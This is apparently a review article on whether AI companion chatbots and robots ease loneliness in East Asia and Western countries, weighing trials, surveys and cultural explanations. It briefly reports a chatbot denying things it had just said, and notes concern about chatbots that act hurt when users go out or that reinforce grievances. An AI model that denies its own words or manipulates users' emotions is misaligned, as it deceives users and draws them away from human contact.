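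Users have also found each other, though the privacy of a chatbot might have prevented it. They swap instructions for setting up a partner, much as Tokyo fans swap badges. The woman who built Zero made songs and mock advertisements with it. She was too shy to share them on Xiaohongshu, so she first sent them to people she knew on the messaging app WeChat. This put her back in touch with old friends, and their encouragement led her to Xiaohongshu, where she made new ones. One is a married woman who now looks out for younger users and talks to them when their AI partner has lost its memory of them or when they seem to be isolating themselves.

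Pang and colleagues think that such contact protects users from withdrawing. However, they accepted only people who posted, and just seven of their 30 participants actively contributed to these communities. Zhang and Li, who didn't require participants to have posted, found that few of their interviewees took part in such communities.

### What the Chinese government allows

China's 2020 rules forbid sexual hints in online content and make platforms responsible for removing them, even from private chats with a chatbot. Lai and Cheon's first author encountered these restrictions while joking with the chatbot With-you about which parts of him she could eat. He played along until she made the joke slightly ruder. The system then withdrew her message, and he asked her not to say such things. She felt humiliated. Another user learned to avoid the banned words, but With-you sometimes denied saying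 things he had just said.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate people. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them how long they have been using it. Companies above a certain size would also need a security assessment. According to Lai and Cheon, the draft also limits emotionally manipulative design. Legal scholar Winston Ma described the draft as a move from policing content to protecting users' emotions.

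Few users will be surprised to be told that their partner is an AI. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees said she knew he was a server somewhere and still got butterflies when he asked about her day. Time reminders might do more than disclosure for the users who had noticed themselves drifting away from friends, and a limit on manipulation could cover a chatbot that acts hurt when its user goes out. Lai and Cheon warn that sudden, unexplained interruptions did the most damage to their participants' trust, and suggest putting reminders at natural pauses. That seems sensible if the aim is to keep users comfortable, but a regulator who wants them to log off might accept some discomfort.

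### Japan and South Korea

In Japan, Masahiro Yamada surveyed more than 8,200 people aged 20 to 59, and nearly 17% reported feelings like love. That share would be surprisingly high for AI alone, but the question may also have covered characters from games and animation. If it did, many of these people may have the kind of attachment that Japan has known since the 1990s, and the figure would be weak evidence about language models.

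Japan has also had its first well-known weddings to language-model partners. In 2025 Yurina Noguchi married a persona she talks to on ChatGPT. Unlike Kondo's hologram, her husband can answer her at length, but he too depends on a company, OpenAI, which can change the model. Her public wedding doesn't prove that the stigma has gone, since Kondo also married publicly and received death threats. A better test would be whether people who don't want to be famous can mention an AI partner at work.

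CareCall, a South Korean service from the internet company Naver, telephones isolated people and talks to them. Its users don't need to be curious about AI romance, follow a blogger or write a personality for the caller, so they are less likely to be enthusiasts than the Chinese interviewees. They also can't shape their companion as those interviewees do, and they don't start the conversation. Comparing people who get these calls with similar people still waiting for them could show the effect of conversation without romance and without most of the self-selection.

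## Trials and year-long studies of companion chatbots in Western countries

Researchers in Europe and North America have run several randomised trials with chatbots. In most, the researchers asked people to start chatting, and in one, people gave up AI for two weeks. Other researchers have followed users for a year. Few participants were in love with a chatbot, and many used ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, so the results apply more directly to everyday companionship than to virtual partners.

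### Relief after a conversation

A short talk with a kind chatbot can make people feel less lonely at the time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* with Jessie, a chatbot they built on GPT-3, an early language model. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* reports that 15 minutes with a helpful, friendly and empathetic version reduced participants' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful version without empathy had a small effect and a deliberately useless one had none, which suggests that people did not feel better only because they were taking part in a study.

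Participants who talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week also felt less lonely. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people got more relief than they expected, but the relief was temporary unless they kept talking to the chatbot.

Someone can feel this relief every day and still be as lonely as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 before each daily chat and 50 afterwards, but is back at 60 by the next evening. After a month and thirty comforting conversations, her usual level of loneliness hasn't changed. A researcher will record a benefit if they question her right after a chat, but not if they ask about her life in general.

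Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, looked for a longer-lasting effect among 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, one group texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who had texted another student were less lonely on the UCLA scale at the end.

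Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Empathy had accounted for the benefit over 15 minutes in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but over two weeks the human partners helped more. Li's explanation, quoted by UBC, is that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Tamagotchis may fit this explanation, since much of their owners' attachment came from looking after them.

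A more ordinary explanation is that the students who texted each other had made an acquaintance. They could meet for lunch, and they were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study. The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because users there became less lonely with the help of human operators they never met. But those users were mostly women in their eighties who lived alone, and may have wanted something different than new students do.

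### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest of these trials had the worst results for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365.

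People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. People can count dinners, so that measure leaves less room for interpretation than a question about loneliness. The chatbot displaced time with other people, and because the trial was randomised, this can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to use chatbots more.

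Fréget, Reshef and Senik had not committed to predicting this outcome. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan they wrote before the trial, set out opposite possibilities. Talking things through with a chatbot might help people with their feelings and bring them closer to others, or it might keep them brooding and take the place of company. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot may sometimes reinforce grievances, making the user a little less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner.

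The researchers call the effects "consistently adverse", which describes their direction, not their size. The effects may still be very small. They planned a trial that could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around the average). If answers to the life-satisfaction question, which runs from 0 to 10, have a standard deviation of 2 points, that difference is 0.12 points, about what would result if one person in eight rated their life one point lower.

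However, the comparison probably understates the conversations' effect on the people who had them. The main analysis counts everyone in the chatbot group, including people who ignored the instruction, and people in the other group could also confide in a chatbot.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the chatbot. Participants were told to talk about personal matters every day for a month, and writing about their worries in a diary every evening might also have made them gloomier. The French trial had no diary-writing group for comparison. The Canadian students who kept a journal wrote only a sentence a day, so their results can't settle the question either.

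### Trials that found no overall effect

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found that Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health (such as feeling part of a community and being pleased with what one does with other people).

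Participants who wanted company more saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The measure counted only how far an answer was from neutral, not whether the impact was good or bad, so someone who rated Replika as very harmful to her friendships scored the same as someone who rated it as very helpful. The result suggests that seeing a chatbot as human increases its effect on the user's social life, at least in the user's own opinion.

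Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a bigger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type to ChatGPT, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked. Neither the way people communicated nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

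Guingrich and Graziano point out that that trial had no group without a chatbot. The kind of conversation made no clear difference, but the trial could not show whether chatting itself had an effect. The laboratory studies of romance games also lacked such a comparison group, since every woman in them had played.

More attention went to the finding that people who used ChatGPT more during the month were worse off at the end of it. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may talk to a chatbot for hours and be lonely at the end of the month, but he would have been lonely without it. Selection is therefore a problem here too, even though the trial was randomised. Heavy use may also have made some people lonelier, but the random assignment can't help show whether it did.

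*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial so similar in design to the French one that the participants may be the same people. On average, 43% of a participant's conversations involved emotional support when participants were told to discuss personal topics, compared with under 10% when they could talk about anything. The instruction in the French trial therefore probably pushed many people into conversations they would rarely have started. According to the paper's title, AI support is better only for people who choose it, but it changes people's later preferences even when they don't. If that is right, the average result in the French trial may look worse than the result for people who confide in a chatbot willingly, but a few weeks of assigned chats could still affect whom the others turn to next time.

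### Two weeks without AI

Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have lost habits that a beginner still has, such as asking a colleague for help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such people by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty of the services.

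Participants who went without companion chatbots for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, but didn't work noticeably longer or shorter hours. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened as the days passed.

Hardly any of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT, so a chatbot can reduce someone's contact with others even if they don't treat it as a friend. None of the older products could have displaced this kind of contact, because people don't ask a Tamagotchi or a scripted boyfriend for recipes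 or ideas.

There are reasons for some caution about this result. The researchers took only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to ChatGPT to accept. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who stayed would make the group look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

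Two weeks after the experiment, the former abstainers were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They reported using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference. Perhaps the former abstainers had kept up the habit of asking people instead of AI. They may also have come to believe that a break from AI was good for them, and answered accordingly.

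### Users followed for a year

Trials of two to four weeks are short, given that people may use companion chatbots for decades. Folk and Dunn, who also worked on the trial with first-year students, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey. At any given time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

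People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Loneliness could therefore both lead to chatbot use and result partly from it.

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they found that less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict less connection. They describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution. They had asked about events such as breakups and moves, but other changes could have affected both chatbot use and feelings of isolation. For example, a woman whose closest friend slowly loses interest in her may turn to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer, even if the chatbot didn't make things worse.

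In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people more like the users in East Asia. These people used Character.AI, an American service that lets people talk to invented or famous characters, including romantic partners. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service.

Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and those who were still heavy users had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The displacement worry predicts this chain of events, but the chain is weak. A user whose involvement was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard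 deviations more well-being. Multiplied together, these figures imply that well-being was lower by about 0.02 standard deviations through this path. On a seven-point life satisfaction question, where these users' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8, that would be less than a twentieth of a point.

According to the paper's abstract, less time with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but the paper's estimates suggest a smaller role. After the researchers controlled for time with people, a link of about −0.06 remained between intensity of use and well-being. This remaining link wasn't statistically significant, but it was three times as large as the part explained by time with people.

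Zhang and colleagues also asked about time with people only in the second survey, together with the questions on chatbot use and well-being, so on this point their year-long study is no better than a single questionnaire. A man whose friends had all moved away before he first opened Character.AI would show the same pattern.

Dropout makes the results harder to trust. Nearly 63% of the original users never answered the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website that recruited them. People with heavier use or higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Each extra standard deviation in intensity of use cut the odds of returning by more than a third, so the second survey missed many of the heavy users, who mattered most to the study.

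Nobody knows how the users who didn't return fared. The study understates the harm if many of them became too withdrawn to answer surveys, and overstates it if many had new jobs and busy social lives. The researchers corrected their results using estimates of how likely each person was to return, but this can't replace the missing information about how those users' year went.

### Why the results differ

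Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials comes from their size. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that each trial could reliably detect. The figures for the French trial and the one that took AI away come from the researchers' planning. The others are rough calculations from the number of people in each group.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Loneliness | Detectable difference |
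|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Life as usual | Rose with personal chats | 0.06 |
| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | Other kinds of chat | No clear difference | about 0.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Fell without AI | 0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | A human peer or a journal | Fell only with the human peer | about 0.4 |
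| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference | about 0.4 |

If a daily chat makes people lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, the French trial should detect it, but the Replika trial almost certainly would not. The Replika trial's finding of no significant effect among 183 people is therefore compatible with the French result. It does count against a large effect in either direction, so three weeks of Replika probably doesn't end many people's loneliness or ruin many friendships. Repeated surveys allowed Zhao and colleagues to detect a smaller difference than they had planned for, but a result that only just reaches significance often turns out smaller in repeat studies.

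The relief that De Freitas and colleagues found is also consistent with this. A chatbot can comfort someone in the evening and also make her a little less likely to phone her sister. The comfort wears off each night, but the calls she doesn't make add up over a month. The French participants, who enjoyed their conversations and ate more dinners alone, seem to be an example.

A small average change can also hide large differences between users. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness could mean that everyone became very slightly lonelier, or that one person in ten became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. Only the second would justify much worry about particular people. A survey by Elon University (2026) of 1,000 Americans who use AI socially suggests that users differ widely in attachment. While 24% would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters,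 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Most would rather talk to friends or family, but 11% would rather talk to the AI.

Even strong attachment may not change how lonely a person is. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 American and British users into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the relationship, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether close users had been lonelier before. Still, the result is consistent with a companion that satisfies a user's wish for closeness during conversations but doesn't change the rest of their social life. Users also felt deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind, much as Galbraith's players could love a character they knew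 was unreal.

### Older people in New York

None of these trials was designed to study people like the typical Hyodol owner. The closest Western counterpart is a pilot programme in New York. According to Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults in the programme talked to an AI chatbot, and the organisers reported a decline in loneliness. As with the studies of Hyodol, a decline alone doesn't show what caused it, even with this many participants.

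Isolated old people will probably still have better results than the French sample, because a chatbot can displace little human contact for someone who already eats dinner alone every night. In Tokyo, the people who rarely saw anyone seemed to gain most from the robot. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that such conversations can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". That may be enough for a widow with no visitors, provided nobody uses the chatbot as a reason to stop looking for people to visit her.

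### Young adults with AI partners

No trials have studied people in love with a chatbot, so the evidence comes from interviews and surveys. Chen interviewed 16 young adults, some of whom used Chinese apps, and 12 of them also agreed to look back through their chat histories and pick out important moments. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their AI partner at some point, and five of those seven had gone back.

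One woman spent a summer texting her companion every night after studying, and gave up video games and calls with her friends. She eventually ended the relationship because it lacked depth, but she says the confidence it gave her helped her make many good friends at college. Researchers measuring her contact with people would have recorded displacement in July and a benefit in October. Starting college could also explain the new friends, since she would have met people there anyway.

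Others described losses they hadn't recovered from. A woman who had turned to a chatbot when she was lonely at university said she now found it hard to comfort other people, because she had grown used to receiving comfort without giving any. Another had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend and called him "probably the biggest victim", though she didn't think it was a big problem.

Most of this research doesn't include the opinions of users' human partners. For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Of these users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware. It was important to 69% of the users that their partner not find out the full extent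 of it.

Some of the figures on secrecy are hard to reconcile. If 55% of users were hiding at least part of their use, about 45% had partners who were fully aware of it. Yet among users whose partners knew something, only 28% said their partner knew about more than half of it. Perhaps many people meant that their partner knew the chatbot existed, not what they said to it. If so, complete openness is rarer than the first set of answers implies.

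People hide an AI partner for different reasons. One man in Chen's study lied to his friends because they were artists who opposed AI, and another expected people to call him crazy. Someone with a wife or girlfriend also has to worry that she might consider it cheating. Less public contempt would help the first two men, but it might not help someone worried about his partner's reaction.

Users in the survey by Willoughby and colleagues also had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their human partners. Half wished that their partner behaved more like the AI. The researchers work with two American institutes that promote marriage, and they call AI relationships "counterfeit", but they acknowledge that the survey can't show which came first. Willoughby told Deseret News (2026) that chatbots may make couples unhappy, or that people in unhappy couples may turn to them. Questioning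 both partners every few months would help establish the order, because even a partner who doesn't know about the chatbot can report when communication got worse.

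## Comparisons between countries and the reasons given for differences

A robot made older people in Tokyo a little less lonely, while a month of daily chatbot conversations left French adults slightly lonelier. These two results seem to support the common belief that East Asians, especially the Japanese, take to artificial companions more easily than Westerners do. A fairer test is to ask people in several countries the same questions. A few teams have done this, but they asked mostly about attitudes, so their results show how willing people are to accept a companion rather than how it affects them.

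### Imagining a conversation with a chatbot

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. In the first, 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups rated the friend highest and the chatbot lowest, but the gap between the stranger and the chatbot was about a quarter of a standard deviation among students of East Asian descent and a full standard deviation among those of European descent.

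The students then read text messages between "Participant A" and a partner. Folk and colleagues told some students that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though the messages were identical. They also told the students that Participant A felt very close to the partner and could imagine a lasting friendship. Students of both backgrounds approved less and felt more uneasy when told the partner was a chatbot, and those of European descent reacted more strongly.

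The second study compared 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. The American participants expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than talking to a chatbot, while the Chinese participants expected the opposite. The Japanese participants were in between.

Results were less uniform for approval of other people's friendships with chatbots. Chinese participants approved of these friendships about as much as friendships between two people. Americans approved of them clearly less than human friendships, and the difference was about as large among Japanese participants. The finding that East Asians disapprove less therefore rests on the Chinese adults and the students in Canada. The students' result also depended on excluding people who misremembered whether the partner was a chatbot. When Folk and colleagues included them, the two groups of students no longer differed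 reliably in approval.

Chinese participants were the most inclined to see human qualities in technology, followed by Japanese and then American participants. In a mediation analysis, this tendency accounted for part of the difference in how much people expected to enjoy a chatbot. Among the students in Canada, a general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain the difference. A single question about whether robots have consciousness did, but the researchers chose that question after seeing the data. The influence may also run the other way, with people who already like the idea of chatting with a machine crediting it with more of a mind.

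None of these 1,659 people talked to a chatbot for the study. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people got more relief from a chatbot than they had expected. If Americans underestimate that relief more than the Chinese do, the two groups might enjoy a real conversation equally. The French trial also showed that enjoyment isn't a reliable guide to loneliness.

### Asking people who have used one

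*Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment* (Scherr, Cao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,096 chatbot users, about a thousand each in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated statements, for example that telling a chatbot their personal thoughts brought relief and comfort. Users in mainland China valued this emotional help most, followed closely by those in Hong Kong. Americans came in the middle on most features. Users in Japan, like those in Germany, showed little enthusiasm for chatbots in general.

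Mainland Chinese users also gave high marks for help with writing, so some of the gap may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more humanlike than Americans did, but no more competent. A general habit of giving high ratings should have raised all three, so it is less likely to explain the whole gap.

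Users in different countries were also judging different products. Mainland Chinese respondents most often named Xiao AI, which resembles Apple's Siri, as their main assistant, while Japanese respondents most often named ChatGPT. The samples weren't representative, and they included only chatbot users, so people who dislike the idea of chatbots are missing.

In mainland China, women valued emotional help from chatbots more than men did, whereas in Germany, Hong Kong and the United States men valued it more. The result for mainland China fits the Chinese interviews about AI partners, in which most participants were women. The interviews alone couldn't have shown this difference between women and men, because of how the researchers recruited participants.

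Social media posts show a similar pattern to the surveys. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses about 950,000 posts from Twitter in the United States and Weibo in China, dated July 2017 to January 2023. Among the posts that the researchers could sort by topic, joking, flirting and other social exchanges with chatbots and voice assistants made up 16.8% in China and 3.7% in the United States. Practical requests, such as setting an alarm, made up 10.9% in China and 44.2% in the United States. The products may explain some of the difference, because Microsoft had designed XiaoIce for conversation, while many Americans were posting about Alexa, which Amazon sells largely as a household helper.

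Attitudes toward AI also differ widely within the "East" and the "West". In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to AI, and less about controlling it, than European Americans did, while African Americans fell between the two groups on connection. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Western countries and found Americans and Britons far more willing than Italians or the Dutch to use AI for emotional support. A study that recruited only Americans would therefore give a quite different account of Western attitudes than one that recruited only Dutch people.

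*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison closest to ordinary use. In the study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They rated it on a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.3 in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States, and 4.0 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers also wanted a Chinese sample, but they couldn't access the model from China.

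In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, casual language and an uneven typing speed. Japanese participants who got these features without extra warmth trusted the chatbot less, saw it less as a friend and were less inclined to use it again. Only about 100 Japanese people tried each version, so the result is tentative. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people used to humanlike machines may be quicker to notice faked human traits.

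This finding seems to contradict Folk and colleagues, who found that Japanese people anthropomorphise technology more than Americans do. Both findings can be true if people readily attribute something like a mind to machines in general but find a particular one stilted. GPT-4o's small talk may also have been less natural in Japanese than in English.

### Spirits in objects

The most popular explanation for East Asian openness is religious, and Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) detail it in *Cultural Differences in People’s Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms*. Shinto, Japan's native religion, holds that divinity lives in mountains, seas and flowers, and some Buddhist teaching allows that even a rock can attain enlightenment. Seeing spirits in things this way is called animism. Medieval Christians, by contrast, ranked everything in a single order, with rocks at the bottom and humans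 just below the angels. On this account, people in Japan see a robot as another part of the natural world, while Europeans see it as intruding on a place reserved for humans.

Yam and colleagues argue that old ways of life can leave lasting habits, even though few people today think about the medieval order of creation when they use a chatbot. They cite research finding that people from regions of China that traditionally grew rice still think differently from people in wheat-growing regions.

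There is only weak evidence that people with animistic beliefs are more welcoming of chatbots, which should be the case if animism were the main reason for the differences in attitude. The students of East Asian and European descent in Canada differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in animism. The Chinese and Japanese adults did score higher on animism than the Americans. But once Folk and colleagues accounted for how much people anthropomorphised technology, animism explained the differences in attitude in only some of their analyses.

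The differences between countries also fit the animism explanation poorly. Shinto is Japanese, yet the Chinese were the keenest on chatbots. Brazil and Mexico are mainly Christian, and people there rated GPT-4o as more humanlike than the Japanese did. Animism may still contribute to attitudes in Japan, but something else must explain the ratings in Brazil, and it could also affect attitudes in East Asia.

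Upbringing seems to matter more than ancestry. Among the East Asian students in Canada, those born elsewhere expected to enjoy a chatbot more than those born there did. But the gap was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and students who had moved to Canada may have had fewer friends nearby.

### Friendly robots on television and in the home

Yam and colleagues think stories about robots shape what people expect from machines. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a robot who saves lives, and Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family and gets their son out of trouble. The best-known American robot of the 1980s was the Terminator. Yam and colleagues also mention research that found American news reports on social robots to be more negative than Chinese and Japanese ones.

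The influence of television is difficult to test because everyone in a country grows up with much the same programmes. Yam and colleagues discuss one result that counts against a large effect. Japanese participants had seen more of robots than Americans had, both in the media and in person, yet both groups preferred humans to robots. Both groups also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and this association was only slightly stronger among the Americans.

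Contact with real robots might shape attitudes more than cartoons do. Japanese students who had seen a robot in person were less negative about robots than those who hadn't, and so were people who had handled an AIBO. But people who like robots are more likely to seek one out, so contact may not have caused the difference.

Familiarity also doesn't explain the results from Folk and colleagues very well. Chinese participants reported more contact with advanced technology than Americans did, but Japanese participants reported no more than the Americans and still expected to enjoy a chatbot more than the Americans did. Another team cited by Yam and colleagues found that Japanese participants met robots in person less often than Europeans did. Contact can also put people off by showing them what a robot can't do.

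Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of these explanations are still untested.

### The case against a robot-loving Japan

Researchers have found for years that Japanese people are less fond of robots than their reputation suggests. In *Walking in the uncanny valley*, French participants felt warmer towards robots and safer with them than Japanese participants did. The same paper describes a survey of several countries by Bartneck and colleagues in which Americans were the most positive.

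Some scholars argue that the government, companies and researchers helped create Japan's reputation for loving robots. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026) summarises their arguments. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson holds that the Japanese government and Japanese companies shaped the public's idea of robots, so nobody should assume that Japanese people naturally love them. Selma Šabanović has described how robotics researchers build stories of Japanese uniqueness around their work. A company that wants to sell robots, or a laboratory that wants a grant, has an obvious interest in saying that Japan has always welcomed them.

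Gray interviewed roboticists and robot owners in Japan in 2025, and many brought up Shinto, Buddhism or the robots of their childhood to explain their work. Gray regards these as "cultural vocabularies", ways that particular groups understand and justify what they do. An engineer may explain building a robot by saying that things have spirits, but this doesn't show that the belief led him to build it, or that the old woman who receives the robot shares the belief.

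But Gray also thinks the critics' analysis is incomplete, because people act on the words they use. One example is Robot Friendly, a scheme started in 2020 by Tomomi Ota, who has lived with a Pepper robot since 2014 and calls people like herself "Robot Partners" rather than owners. Cafés, shops and hotels that accept robots put a blue sticker in the window, and volunteers who live with robots recruit more businesses. Before the scheme, people often left their robot at home because they weren't sure it would be welcome or have anywhere to sit.

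One volunteer, an older man in Tokyo, told Gray that he had doubted whether he could go on loving a robot. After four years with his LOVOT, he says he can't imagine life without her. He also believes that the Japanese may be readier than others to treat a robot as family. Whether or not he is right, the belief gives him a reason to take the robot out and ask shopkeepers to let it in, and he talks to people along the way. A shared vocabulary could affect social isolation in this way even if it is poor evidence of what most Japanese people feel, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. The same sticker might work just as well in a Hamburg café, with no mention of Shinto.

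### Marriage, living alone and public money

Some differences between countries may have little to do with how people see machines. Japan's government has promoted robots for years because the population is ageing and the workforce is shrinking. In South Korea, local authorities often supply the Hyodol doll, so a widow who gets one free from the welfare centre may be no fonder of robots than a widow in England whose council doesn't offer them.

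Family pressure could work in a similar way for younger people. Some Chinese women said that an AI boyfriend spared them questions about marriage and children. A woman with the same temperament would have less reason to want one if she lived where relatives rarely asked such questions.

Living alone might affect how much a companion helps as well as who wants one, since the people in Tokyo who saw others least seemed to gain most from the robot. If more of the old people in one country live alone, comparing national averages could make its culture seem fonder of robots when the difference is due to living arrangements.

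These explanations are easier to test than the religious one, because people in the same country differ in their circumstances. Researchers could compare women in China and Germany who face similar pressure to marry, or old people in both countries who live alone. If the gap between the countries were smaller within these groups, circumstances would account for part of it. Scherr and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, but not for any of these circumstances.

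Variation by age suggests that attitudes can differ widely among people with the same religious history. According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of young adults in six economies, including Japan, Germany and the United States, think AI romance will make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Young and old people in Japan share a religious history and largely the same robot cartoons, so neither can explain any gap between them.

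### Attachment to Japanese characters abroad

People outside Japan also love fictional characters. *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of 977 anime fans who had a "waifu" or "husbando", a character they regard as something like a wife or husband. More than half lived in the United States, 78% were men, and their average age was about 26.

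Fans who chose a character for looks tended to feel more sexual attraction, and those who chose one for personality felt a closer emotional connection. Looks, personality and similarity to the fan were all associated with feelings of love, but the size of the character's role in the story made no difference. Men reported more sexual attraction, and women reported more emotional connection.

These are ordinary reasons for liking somebody, and none requires a belief in spirits. The survey and the English-language forum posts that Karhulahti and Välisalo analysed show that people far from Japan can form such bonds. The survey can't show whether they do so as often as people in Japan, because everyone in it already had a bond with a character. Fans of Japanese animation have also chosen to take up part of Japanese popular culture, and they might differ from other Americans in other ways. The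 survey didn't cover whether having a waifu makes anyone lonelier or less inclined to date.

### Why the trials don't compare East with West

The table sorts the main studies that followed people over time and measured loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports MIT and OpenAI's trial.

| | Robot or doll | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia, older people | BOCCO emo in Tokyo, PIO in Seoul, Hyodol | Empty |
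| East Asia, younger adults | Empty | Nearly empty |
| Western countries, older people | AIBO, Paro and Pepper, mostly in care homes | New York pilot, with no comparison group |
| Western countries, students and general adults | Empty | French trial, MIT and OpenAI, Guingrich and Graziano, Canadian first-year students |

Nearly all the evidence from East Asia is in the top left cell and nearly all the evidence on chatbots is in the bottom right, so comparing the two changes the region, the age group and the device at once. The Tokyo participants were also lonely from the start, and their robot had human operators.

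The trials so far can't show whether East Asians benefit more than other people from companions of any kind. The results are consistent with that, but they would have been the same if culture made no difference, and robots helped lonely widows everywhere while daily personal chats made the average adult slightly lonelier everywhere.

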